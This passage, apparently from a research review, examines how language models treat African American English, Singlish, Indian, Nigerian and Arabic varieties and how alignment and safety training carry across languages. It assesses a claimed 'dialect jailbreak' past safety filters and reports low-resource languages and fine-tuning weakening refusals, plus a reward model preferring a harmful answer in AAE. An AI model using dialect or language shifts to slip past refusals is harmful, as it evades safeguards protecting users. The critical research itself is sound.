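| Singlish, no biography | 0.8% |

Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect gets past safety filters that a stated identity triggers. The figures don't support that description for AAE prompts, which were refused slightly more often than the control. The large drop in refusals comes from removing the biography. Only Singlish prompts were refused clearly less often than the control.

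Most of the refusals also had nothing obvious to do with safety. Of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals, only 38 were outright refusals, and the user who said he was White received the most (15, against seven for the user who said he was Black). The other 97.8% were responses such as a request for the full prompt, which is reasonable when the user has sent only part of a sentence. The requests weren't harmful either, so the experiment can't show whether dialect helps a harmful request avoid refusal.

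The most useful comparison is between the biographies, because they differ by only one word. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 8.2 percentage points more often with "Black" in the biography than with "White". It should have completed the sentence for both users, so this is a real difference in service, even if the extra failures were requests for clarification. No biography leaves out race, as "I'm a sales executive" would, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise from 4.5% to 20.7% comes from stating a race at all.

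The study also found that answers to dialect instructions were less "sanitized". A classifier estimated how negatively each answer portrayed its subject, from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. Answers were more negative than the control by 0.006 for AAE and 0.016 for Singlish. Readers would be unlikely to notice such small differences.

In the paper's example, the printed responses don't support its claim that the models were blunter about a former congressman's conviction when the instruction was in dialect. The wording it quotes about corruption charges comes from Qwen's answer to the plain SAE control, and Gemma's answer to the Singlish instruction doesn't mention the conviction.

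A more basic weakness is that one constructed phrase represents each dialect. The AAE instruction begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and the rest of it, as printed, contains a garbled phrase that isn't AAE. The Singlish one begins "Eh, I need help with this leh". Thousands of responses to the same phrase estimate its effect precisely but don't show how the effect would vary with other wordings. Gemma may have asked fewer questions after the Singlish instruction because of how the task was worded. The sentence after the instruction was always in SAE, so this is also a much weaker test of dialect than a whole message in AAE.

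### Why the results differ

These findings are compatible with Hofmann and colleagues' result, because a race name, a dialect label and a self-description give a model different information. The evidence for improvement is strongest when the prompt names a race. Overt prejudice was lower in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-3, and lower in Llama 3 70B after alignment than before. The pattern is similar in hiring when first names suggest a race. Törnberg found a slight preference for Black names over white ones and a larger preference, of 7.6 percentage points, for Arab names.

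Dialect labels have probably had much less attention than race labels. A developer who wants to prevent racist answers will test what a model says about Black people long before testing what it says about people who write in Alemannic. The label "AAVE" is harder to classify because its first two letters stand for "African American". If models treated it as a race name, it should have improved their judgements in side-by-side rating, but it worsened them in DeepSeek and GPT.

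Self-descriptions also differ because they test how a model treats a user rather than what it says about a group. A model could describe Black people favorably and still ask a Black user for clarification more often. Hofmann and colleagues' adjectives would not reveal this, just as Gemma's refusal rates would not reveal a prejudiced description.

This account is plausible but unproven. All the models in the three studies had already been through alignment, and none of the studies tested an earlier version of the same model. The studies can therefore identify the biases that remain, but they can't show which ones training reduced. The bias against German dialects, for example, could have been even worse before alignment.

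Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, came closer to a direct comparison. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 a total of 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice, where the correct advice never depended on race. They signalled the user's race, Black or white, through a first name, an explicit statement, earlier conversations by real users or, for Black users only, a question in AAE.

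One study measured how far a cue shifted the model's answer to each question from its no-cue answer, then compared the shifts across different cues that the user was Black. These shifts had a correlation of about 0.84 between names and stated race, but only about 0.49 on average between African American English and the other cues. This seems to show that models respond similarly to names and stated race, but differently to dialect.

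But the high correlation between names and stated race may reflect their shared format. The prompts gave both in a note beginning "MEMORY:" before the question, while the AAE version rewrote the question itself. The note alone could change the answers, whatever it said. Black and white names changed them almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.99, so very little of the change can have come from race.

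Comparing average answers for Black and white users is more informative because it uses the same format for names and for stated race. Names and earlier conversations made little difference, but stated race and AAE often mattered. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured white users. A recent commercial model can therefore still treat users differently when a prompt states their race, even though training seems to have addressed that cue most.

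### An experiment to separate the cues

Tonneau and colleagues didn't include a dialect label, and they stated the user's race in the third person ("User is a Black male"). A single experiment could fill both gaps. It would start with a large set of messages by AAE speakers, each with an SAE version, and ask a model to make the same decision about every writer, such as whether to offer an interview. The researchers would then add one sentence to each message:

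| Added sentence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| None | The effect of the dialect alone |
| "The writer is a sales executive." | The effect of adding any biography |
| "The writer is Black." | A race name |
| "The writer uses African American English." | A dialect label |
| "I'm Black." | A self-description |

The last three would need matching versions for white or SAE-speaking writers, and each would need several wordings so that no result depended on one phrase. The model would judge one message at a time, and the researchers would run everything on the same model before and after alignment.

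If alignment has mainly corrected responses to race names, "The writer is Black" should lead to better decisions after alignment than before, while the dialect label should change them much less. If it matters who makes the statement, "I'm Black" and "The writer is Black" should have different effects. The SAE messages with an AAE label would show the label's effect without the dialect, and the AAE messages with the same label would show whether it increases or reduces the dialect penalty.

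## How well models understand and answer people who write in regional English

Most people who write to a chatbot in Nigerian English or African American English want it to understand the question, answer correctly and reply politely. Studies since 2024 have found that models do this less well for them than for people who write in Standard American English. The gap persists in models as recent as GPT-5.5, although there it is only a few percentage points of accuracy.

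### What native speakers thought of the replies

In 2024, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* reported how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered everyday messages in ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. Both models are old, but the study is still useful because native speakers judged the replies, including their tone.

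Each speaker rated replies to messages in their own variety on a scale of 1 to 5. The first column of figures below compares the ratings of GPT-3.5's normal replies to the eight other varieties with those of its replies to standard English. The second shows how the ratings for those eight varieties changed when the prompt told GPT-3.5 to match the style of the message. The third shows the further change when GPT-4, rather than GPT-3.5, matched the style.

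| Quality | Eight varieties vs standard English | GPT-3.5 told to imitate | GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, both imitating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | −9% | −6% | +10% |
| Stereotyping | +19% | +10% | +14% |
| Condescension | +15% | no significant change | no significant change |

These percentages are relative to the ratings for standard English, so if replies to standard English scored 2.0 for stereotyping, replies to the other varieties would score about 2.4. Speakers found the replies to Jamaican and Singaporean English especially condescending. Among the eight varieties, only African American English got replies that didn't score worse for stereotyping than replies to standard English.

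GPT-4 seemed to understand the messages better than GPT-3.5, but its imitations were more stereotyped. The stereotyping rating for replies to standard English rose by 39%, so the gap between these replies and those to other varieties narrowed mainly because the standard English ones got worse.

Different people rated each variety, so part of any gap could come from how strictly each group used the scale. The messages also came from different sources, with the Indian and Nigerian ones taken from personal letters, the Singaporean ones from text messages and the American ones from Reddit. GPT-4 always received the instruction to imitate, so the study can't show whether its normal replies were better than GPT-3.5's.

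Fleisig and colleagues also measured what share of each message's distinctive features GPT-3.5 kept in its normal reply. It kept 78% for American English and 72% for British English, but only 16% for Indian, 13% for Nigerian, 10% for Kenyan and 2% to 4% for the other five. This contrast is partly a result of which features were counted, because those for standard English include ones like the "-s" in "that helps", which appear in almost any standard reply. Spelling is clearer evidence that the model defaulted to American English. British spelling appeared in 45% of the British messages but only about 5% of the replies to them.

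### Reasoning questions rewritten by AAE speakers

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built the ReDial benchmark from problems with right answers, such as maths problems, which avoids reasonable disagreements about tone. They hired 13 speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite 1,216 prompts from seven existing tests, keeping every fact needed for the answer. Other AAE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who didn't speak AAE checked that no essential information had changed.

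These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over 13 models:

| Task | SAE | AAE | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.2 | 56.3 | 6.9 |
| Maths | 76.8 | 70.6 | 6.2 |
| Logic | 62.2 | 56.4 | 5.8 |
| Planning | 30.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 |
| All | 59.7 | 52.9 | 6.8 |

The labels for maths and logic seem to be swapped in the paper's tables, and the table here corrects this. For example, OpenAI's o1 has a "logic" score of 94.7%. That matches 284 correct answers out of the 300 maths questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of the 362 logic questions rounds to 94.7%.

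The losses varied a lot between models:

| Model | SAE | AAE | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | 11.4 |

About four fifths of GPT-4o's lost answers came from the planning questions, which ask how quickly someone could finish a set of steps when some can happen at the same time. GPT-4o solved 78.3% of these in SAE and 31.2% in AAE. When the prompt told it to reason step by step, the figures were 76.2% and 66.2%, and its overall loss fell to 4.3 points. With the same instruction, however, GPT-4's loss grew from 6.7 to 11.5 points.

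Some of the mistakes came from grammar. GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function" as a general statement and missed the instruction about what to name the function. Other mistakes came from word choice. For example, speakers of African American English sometimes rephrased "encode the answer" using "wrap it up".

AAE text is also harder for models to predict, so Lin and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar-looking text would lower performance as much. They added typos to the SAE prompts until these were as hard to predict as the AAE ones. The larger models still did worse on AAE.

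### The same test on newer models

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, removed duplicates from ReDial, reworded some instructions, corrected the standard English versions and tested eight newer models. All eight were less accurate overall in African American English (AAE) than in standard English, by 1.5 to 5.7 points. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 91.1% right in standard English and 88.0% in AAE. That 3.1-point drop means about a third more wrong answers (12.0% instead of 8.9%). o1 had a similar drop in 2024, but the prompts have changed too much to judge progress by comparing the two.

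Yang also compared AAE with other changes to the prompts in a set of smaller open models. AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while typos, odd capitals and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.2 points. Deleting 15% of the letters made the prompts harder to predict than AAE did, yet it lowered accuracy less. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar text doesn't fully explain the drop.

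Neither study fully separates the effect of dialect from the effect of paraphrasing. Typos leave a question's wording intact, but a person who rewrites the question may make it slightly vaguer, whatever dialect they use. For example, "wrap it up" is less precise than "encode the answer" in any variety of English. A useful control would be to have speakers of Standard American English rewrite the same prompts in a casual style of that dialect.

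How models split text into tokens doesn't seem to be the main cause either. AAE text needs slightly more tokens per word, but when Yang made nine models read the prompts character by character, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four. Both studies measured accuracy only in finished models, so they can't show when the gap arose. Ryan and colleagues' before-and-after test of American, Indian and Nigerian English addresses that question more directly.

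### Indian, Nigerian and other Englishes

Researchers have tested other varieties of English less thoroughly than AAE. A 2025 study by Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi used real conversations in American and Indian English to test whether models could predict a target word or choose it from a list. The models did consistently worse on Indian English, according to *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026).

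*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could identify which national variety of English somebody was using. Language models generated matching conversations in nine varieties, including Indian, Nigerian and Philippine English, by applying rules that native speakers had checked. Even the best models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.1, were right only about 70% of the time, and no model reached 40% on Canadian English. The models most often mistook other varieties for American or British English.

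Oh and colleagues argue that such mistakes lead to worse service. If a British customer asks a shopping agent for red pants, for example, the agent should buy underwear, not trousers. But the 70% figure is weak evidence about comprehension, because their benchmark doesn't measure how often a wrong guess leads to a wrong answer. A model can understand a question from Lagos without identifying the writer as Nigerian, and many people would struggle to tell written Canadian English from American English.

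### Arabic dialects

Arabic is a useful comparison because its speakers use Modern Standard Arabic for most formal writing but speak very different regional dialects. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested 19 open models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on about 3,000 multiple-choice questions that people had translated into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. The models' performance varied considerably between dialects. Because the questions were the same in each dialect, subject matter can't explain much of this variation.

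A high score on multiple-choice questions doesn't mean that a model can write in a dialect. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and on other tasks, including continuing a conversation in a dialect that the prompt specified. Large commercial models did extremely well on the multiple-choice questions but less well on the other tasks. Models built mainly for Arabic did better than multilingual models of similar size. GPT-5 graded the conversation replies, so the scores for dialect writing depend partly on GPT-5's own competence in the dialects.

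### Dialect made by rules and dialect written by speakers

Hiring speakers to rewrite thousands of prompts is expensive, so many tests use automatically generated dialect text. The best-known tool for English is *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), which is based on the eWAVE atlas. It has 189 grammatical rules and covers 50 varieties.

A program first analyzes the grammar of a Standard American English sentence and then applies the rules for the chosen dialect. For example, the rule for passives in colloquial Singapore English puts "give" after the subject, followed by the person who acts and the plain form of the verb, so "John was scolded by his boss" becomes "John give his boss scold". The program always applies a rule if the feature is obligatory in the dialect, 60% of the time if the feature is moderately common, and 30% of the time if it is rare.

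Synthetic dialect text makes large comparisons easier. Ziems and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a small model from before the chatbot era, on questions about short passages. It scored 81.8 out of 100 in Standard American English, 76.6 in synthetic African American English, 76.1 in synthetic Indian English and 68.8 in synthetic Singapore English.

The main weakness is that the rules change grammar but not vocabulary or idiom, so no rule would turn "encode the answer" into "wrap it up". When Lin and colleagues applied rules of this kind to their SAE prompts, models made more mistakes as the number of AAE features increased, but even the most heavily altered prompts reduced performance less than the speakers' versions did. Tests with synthetic AAE therefore probably understate the losses AAE speakers experience.

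Ziems and colleagues found the opposite for Indian English. RoBERTa's score fell by 5.7 points on the synthetic questions, but by only 4.1 once Indian English speakers had corrected or removed the program's ungrammatical changes, which had appeared in about a third of the questions. Faulty rules can therefore exaggerate a loss. Because the speakers didn't write questions of their own, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of vocabulary and idioms that the rules leave out.

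A language model can also apply the rules, as in *Trans-EnV* (2025), which converted six benchmarks into 38 varieties of English. Seven models were less accurate on the converted versions. However, Oh and colleagues found mistakes in the instructions that guided the conversion. One example changed "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum", which omits when the visit happened. A model that fails a question about when something happened may therefore have understood the dialect but been missing the information it needed. Native speakers preferred Oh and colleagues' own conversions in about 99% of comparisons.

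### When a model "corrects" the user's dialect

When people use language models to finish or edit their writing, the model can replace their dialect without being asked. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested for this with a new collection, REAL-AAE, which contains 17,479 sets of three texts: a tweet in AAE, a translation into SAE, and a translation of that back into AAE. Gemini 3 Flash did all the translating, and three AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the sets.

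The researchers split each tweet and its SAE translation in two, gave a model the first part and asked which of two endings continued it better. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, the model chose between "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". Five of the six open models chose the SAE ending.

In the main test, Phi-4 chose the Standard American English (SAE) ending 59.9% of the time after African American English (AAE) text. Gemma-3 was the exception and chose the AAE ending 63.4% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 stayed near 50% whichever dialect came first, so its choice hardly depended on the user's dialect.

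The researchers later used 2,000 held-out sets to test a way of reducing the preference, called activation steering. Before any steering, the models chose the matching ending this often, in percent:

| Model | AAE ending after AAE text | SAE ending after SAE text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 43.8 | 75.5 |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3 | 88.6 |
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 89.1 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 79.7 |
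| Mistral | 29.5 | 88.6 |

Phi-4's result barely changed, but Gemma-3 went from choosing AAE 63.4% of the time to 42.9%. That drop is much too large to be chance in a random sample of this size. The researchers say only that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, so it's unclear whether Gemma-3 is an exception.

Another measure used the probabilities that a model gave to the two endings:

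bias = [log P(SAE ending) − log P(AAE ending)] after SAE text + [log P(SAE ending) − log P(AAE ending)] after AAE text

If a model follows the user's dialect, the first bracket is positive and the second is negative, so they roughly cancel out. A large positive total means that the model favours SAE whatever the user writes. The researchers compared this score for tweets with different kinds of AAE grammar:

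- Sentence structure, especially negative concord, in which a sentence has more than one negative word ("ain't nobody"), had the highest score in all six models.
- Markers before the verb, as in "she done finished", also had a fairly strong effect.
- Auxiliary forms such as "we was" and "finna", and habitual "be", had smaller effects.

In Hofmann and colleagues' study, habitual "be" triggered the strongest stereotypes. The features that most affect how a model judges a writer may therefore differ from those that most affect whether it keeps the writer's dialect. But Hofmann and colleagues tested short, matched phrases, while this study compared whole tweets, which also differ in length and subject.

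The SAE endings also had an advantage unrelated to dialect, because Gemini wrote them and people on Twitter wrote the AAE ones. A language model may assign a higher probability to another model's tidy prose. AAE spelling also varies ("Imma", "I'ma", "I'mma"), and a model that divides its probability between several spellings gives less to each. The back-translated AAE texts would make a fairer comparison, since Gemini wrote those too. The test measured a choice between two endings, so it can't show how often a writing assistant would change "Imma" in a user's draft.

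The back-translations did help test whether models detect the same emotion in both dialects. The researchers selected posts for which a model gave the same label (positive, negative or neutral) to both AAE versions, so that changes introduced by translation were less likely to affect the result. The label for the SAE version still differed in 13% of these cases for Gemma-3 and 48% for Llama 3.1 70B. A company that uses such a model to sort customer complaints could therefore misjudge how upset an AAE speaker is.

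### Should a model reply in the user's dialect?

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiaLLM* that a model that understands every variety of English but answers in only one has solved half the problem. For example, an Indian customer might ask a company to "prepone" a delivery, meaning to bring it forward, and get a reply in standard American English. Painter and colleagues want people to have the option of a reply in their own variety, though they don't think every speaker needs one.

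In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans how a model should write in seven situations, including customer service, email and text messages. The most popular answers were to always use standard English or to let the user switch between standard English and African American English (AAE). Respondents tended to want standard English in formal settings, especially email. They were more open to the model matching their dialect automatically in text messages, but elsewhere they generally preferred to choose for themselves.

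Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge AAE written by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral, without saying which texts came from a model. Participants rated their agreement that a text contained features of AAE from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). GPT-4o mini used the dialect more heavily than the people it was imitating. Real interviews with Black Americans scored 0.18, while the model's continuations of those interviews scored 1.18.

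On average, the annotators didn't find the models' AAE mocking or offensive, except in Llama 3's continuations of tweets, which scored 0.14 for mockery (the real tweets scored −0.79) and close to neutral for offence. Some individual outputs were also bad. In one reply, Mixtral spelled "to" as "tuh" and "for" as "fo'", and an annotator strongly agreed that it sounded like someone making fun of Black Americans. The prompts included real examples of AAE, so a chatbot without them might do worse.

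Oh and colleagues found that speakers of other varieties also dislike exaggeration. Their linguists said that models should avoid up to 90% of a dialect's grammatical features in replies, even though people use many of them in conversation. Speakers of six varieties then compared replies that followed this advice with replies that used the dialect more freely. They preferred the restrained version 81% of the time and the freer one 4% of the time. The preference was weakest in India, at 53%, and strongest in Ireland, at 99%. The comparison didn't include replies in standard American English, so it doesn't show whether speakers want a model to use their dialect at all.

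The speakers in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* were divided too. One Nigerian was "glad chatgpt is almost thinking and responding like people like me". A Singaporean called one reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy", and an AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot using AAE at all. These reactions suggest that automatically matching every user's dialect would be a mistake, even if models could do it well.

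A model has more reason to keep the dialect when it edits the user's own words, because the result goes out under the user's name. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a study of Black users of AI writing tools, as evidence that such corrections can be hurtful. But many of Sandoval and colleagues' participants wanted standard English for email, so a tool that always preserved AAE would sometimes be wrong too. Asking the user or offering a setting would be better.

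*Versteasch du mi?* (2026), whose authors speak South Tyrolean German and Kurdish varieties, argues that whether models should handle non-standard language is fundamentally a political question. A setting can let each user choose the style of the reply, but it can't fix a model's poor comprehension. Someone who writes in AAE and wants answers in standard English still needs the model to understand the question.

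## English dialects and other languages before and after alignment

Most of the tests described so far used finished models, so they can't show which stage of training produced a gap. In 2024, Ryan and colleagues compared models of about 7 billion parameters at different stages. Alignment helped these models understand American, Indian and Nigerian English, but it helped far more with American English. Most of the difference arose during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and preference training added little.

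### A guessing game in three varieties of English

The test used transcripts of people playing a game like Taboo, in which one player describes a secret answer without using certain words and the other tries to guess it. In one American transcript, the clues include a famous company boss and a phone with a bitten fruit as its symbol, and the answer is Steve Jobs. Ryan and colleagues cut each transcript off just before the right guess and asked a model to guess the answer. They used only games the human players had won, so the clues in every transcript had been enough for at least one person.

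They tested four chat models and most of the earlier versions of each. Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2 started from Llama 2, while Zephyr and Starling started from Mistral 7B. Before alignment, Llama 2 got about 5% of the answers right and Mistral about 8%, with a gap of only about 1 percentage point between the varieties. SFT then raised Mistral's accuracy by this many points:

| Fine-tuned version | American | Nigerian | Indian |
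|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT (became Zephyr) | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (became Starling) | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

In OpenChat, American English gained 16.0 points more than Indian English, close to the study's largest gap after alignment, 17.1 points. Preference training significantly improved Zephyr's accuracy in American English. It made no significant difference to Starling, although Nigerian English had the largest drop. Preference training may therefore have widened the gap a little. Meta never released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so the effects of its two training stages can't be separated.

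The pattern doesn't hold for every model. In Yi, a Chinese model that had only SFT, accuracy rose by 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in American English and 2.4 in Nigerian English.

The similar scores before alignment also don't prove that the base models understood the three varieties equally well. A base model continues text and may not produce a guess, which would keep its score low in every variety. Suppose a model can work out 60% of the American answers and 45% of the Indian ones, but gives a usable guess only 12.5% of the time. It will score 7.5% and 5.6%, a gap of about 2 points. If SFT teaches it to give a usable guess 60% of the time, the scores rise to 36% and 27%, and the gap grows to 9 points with no change in the model's understanding.

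The form of the answer affected the scores of Alibaba's Qwen. Its chat version at first scored worse than its base version because it explained its guesses and exceeded the ten-token limit. With a higher limit and its usual chat format, it did best in American English, like most of the other models.

This could explain part of the growth in Mistral's gap. Mistral SFT was right roughly 37% of the time in American English and 23% in Indian English. At the same ratio, the base model's 8% in American English would correspond to about 5% in Indian English, a gap of 3 points instead of the actual 1. But small differences between such low scores are hard to interpret. SFT may have created most of the gap or exposed a weakness left by pretraining.

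Ryan and colleagues also didn't count how much of the fine-tuning data was in Indian or Nigerian English, so they couldn't test the obvious possible explanation that there were too few examples in those varieties.

### Languages that improved by accident

Alignment intended for English also improved models' performance in many other languages. Ryan and colleagues gave the models two tests in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. In the first, multiple-choice reading comprehension, alignment improved results in most languages and never made results significantly worse. In the second, models had to answer a question by copying the right words from a passage. Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

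The difference may come from the fine-tuning data. Tülu's developers meant to train an English assistant, but 13.1% of the messages in their SFT data were in other languages. More than four fifths of these came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. Zephyr learned from UltraChat, which is 99.9% English. These are the numbers of messages in some of the languages:

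| Language | Tülu 2 | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,146,844 | 1,458,969 |
| Spanish | 33,091 | 876 |
| Korean | 23,293 | 4 |
| Russian | 9,137 | 13 |
| Indonesian | 3,761 | 3 |
| Bengali | 71 | 0 |

The best evidence comes from comparing Zephyr with Starling. Both started from Mistral, so pretraining can't explain why Zephyr got worse in most languages and Starling got better. Starling's fine-tuning data overlapped with Tülu's, including the ShareGPT conversations. But Zephyr's and Starling's datasets also differ in subject and quality. Ryan and colleagues write that the multilingual data "explains" the improvement, but acknowledge that they didn't test the effect of any single change to the training.

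On the copying task, every chat model did worse in Bengali after alignment, by 12.7% in Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% in Zephyr, 8.2% in Tülu and 0.8% in Starling. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of Bengali data, since the 71 Bengali messages in Tülu's set make up only about 0.005% of it. However, Tülu's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages, including Bengali, after training on the same 71 messages, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation. The results may differ because choosing a letter from A to D mainly requires understanding Bengali, while copying an answer also requires producing it.

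Tülu's reading comprehension improved most in English, so speakers of other languages got a better model but fell further behind English speakers.

### Safety training in ten languages

If refusals fail because safety training is mostly in English, giving a model the same safety training in other languages should fix the problem. *The Language Barrier* tested this with Llama 2 7B. Shen and colleagues machine-translated Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harm, to train the model in ten languages. Five were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian).

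The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that were harmful. It includes Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained on its own data, for comparison.

| Version | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| After SFT in ten languages | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| After SFT and RLHF in ten languages | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 |

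SFT reduced the rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages but only 9.8 points in the low-resource ones. As in the guessing game, almost all of the gap appeared at this stage. RLHF then reversed part of this reduction in both groups.

The reward model seems to be one reason why RLHF failed. Shen and colleagues tested how often it scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. It did so 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, about the same as guessing. Its training data included translated preference pairs in all ten languages, but it apparently learned nothing useful from those in low-resource languages. Fine-tuning on safety examples in a single low-resource language didn't help either, even in that language.

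Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is probably pretraining. They reason that the alignment data were balanced across languages, so a shortage of them can't be the cause. But the data were balanced only in quantity. Machine translation into Kamba or Igbo may be much worse than into Spanish, and a model can't learn much from garbled examples. The poor results could therefore come from bad translations, weak pretraining or both.

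They also tested their conclusion more directly with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. After the same fine-tuning, ALMA gave harmful answers 68.2% of the time in the low-resource languages and 55.0% of the time in the high-resource languages. Both rates were 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's, so the gap was still 13.2 points. This supports the idea that more pretraining improves safety a little in general, but not that it closes the gap. A better test would add a large amount of text in the five low-resource languages alone.

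The rates also leave out irrelevant responses, which made up most of the base model's output both before and after SFT. The base model gave relevant responses to 33.0% of the requests in high-resource languages and 24.8% in low-resource ones, and SFT raised these figures to 37.8% and 28.2%. Llama 2 Chat gave relevant responses 90.8% of the time in high-resource languages but only 36.8% in low-resource ones, so its 21.4-point gap is based on nearly all of its high-resource responses but only about a third of its low-resource ones.

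The pretraining explanation has since spread further than this evidence justifies. Lemofouet and colleagues cite *The Language Barrier* for a strong link between failed refusals and uneven pretraining. But they also report a 2025 finding by Upadhayay and Behzadan that fine-tuning an already aligned model on a new language can make it less safe, even if all the new examples are harmless. A developer who adds Hausa to a finished English assistant could therefore weaken its refusals while improving its Hausa.

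### English training that reduced toxicity in 17 languages

Preference training in English can carry over well in a different kind of safety task. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained base models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models the beginnings of offensive texts in 17 languages and had them write 25 short continuations of each. This is how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, in percent:

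| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

To save computing power, Li and colleagues trained less than 2% of the weights in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and they think this is why toxicity fell less in those models.

Li and colleagues also offer a good explanation of how English training could have this effect. A language model contains many small units, called neurons, that make certain words more likely when active. In mGPT, they found 36 neurons, out of nearly 200,000, that promoted toxic words and responded to toxic prompts in many languages. DPO made these neurons less active whatever the language. When they suppressed the same neurons directly in the original model, its average toxicity score across the 17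 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. This is strong evidence that the neurons cause toxic text in many languages.

Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Li and colleagues also measured how closely mGPT's internal representations of sentences in each language matched those of their English translations. Toxicity fell more in languages with closer matches (correlation 0.73). The closest matches included Spanish, German and Dutch, which are both related to English and plentiful in the training data, so the correlation can't separate the effects of these two factors.

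These results are compatible with *The Language Barrier* because the tasks are different. A model can write less toxic text just by making certain words less likely, but to refuse a harmful request it has to identify what the user is asking for, recognise the harm and respond in a new way. A politely worded harmful request may contain no toxic words. The 17 languages also included no low-resource ones, because the tool that scored toxicity didn't support any. The study does rule out the general claim that English preference training affects only English.

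It also suggests that pretraining and alignment may jointly produce a gap. Alignment may teach the model a behaviour, while pretraining determines how far that behaviour spreads. A gap could then appear during alignment because weak pretraining in a language prevents the behaviour from carrying over to it.

### Reward models and African American English

Dialects may work differently from separate languages, since a model that knows English already understands most sentences in African American English (AAE). In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open reward models on AAE to look for problems in preference training itself.

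The researchers started with RewardBench, a standard test in which each item has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. They removed items containing computer code, which left 1,843. They then translated all three parts of each item into African American English (AAE), using ten grammar rules and ten rules that respell words to reflect pronunciation. A reward model was counted as correct if it gave the preferred answer the higher score.

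All 17 reward models were less accurate in African American English (AAE) than in standard English, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 in the two worst cases. The drop was significant in 12 of them. When a user asked for their partner's phone PIN, one model preferred a refusal in standard English but the answer "1234" in AAE. For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, another model correctly preferred a sympathetic answer in standard English but preferred a flat refusal in AAE.

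The respelling rules make the size of the drop uncertain. AAE speakers had rated the altered texts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. Some of the printed examples are hard to read in any dialect, such as "abat" for "about" and "eat otha" for "each other". Mire and colleagues didn't compare the respellings with random misspellings, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with AAE.

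They also tested whether reward models give lower scores to AAE in general. With the machine translations, all 17 models gave clearly higher scores to the standard English version. With 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them the tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. The human-written texts had no prompts, so they aren't typical of what a reward model scores. But they are real AAE, and they provide no evidence that reward models consistently score it lower.

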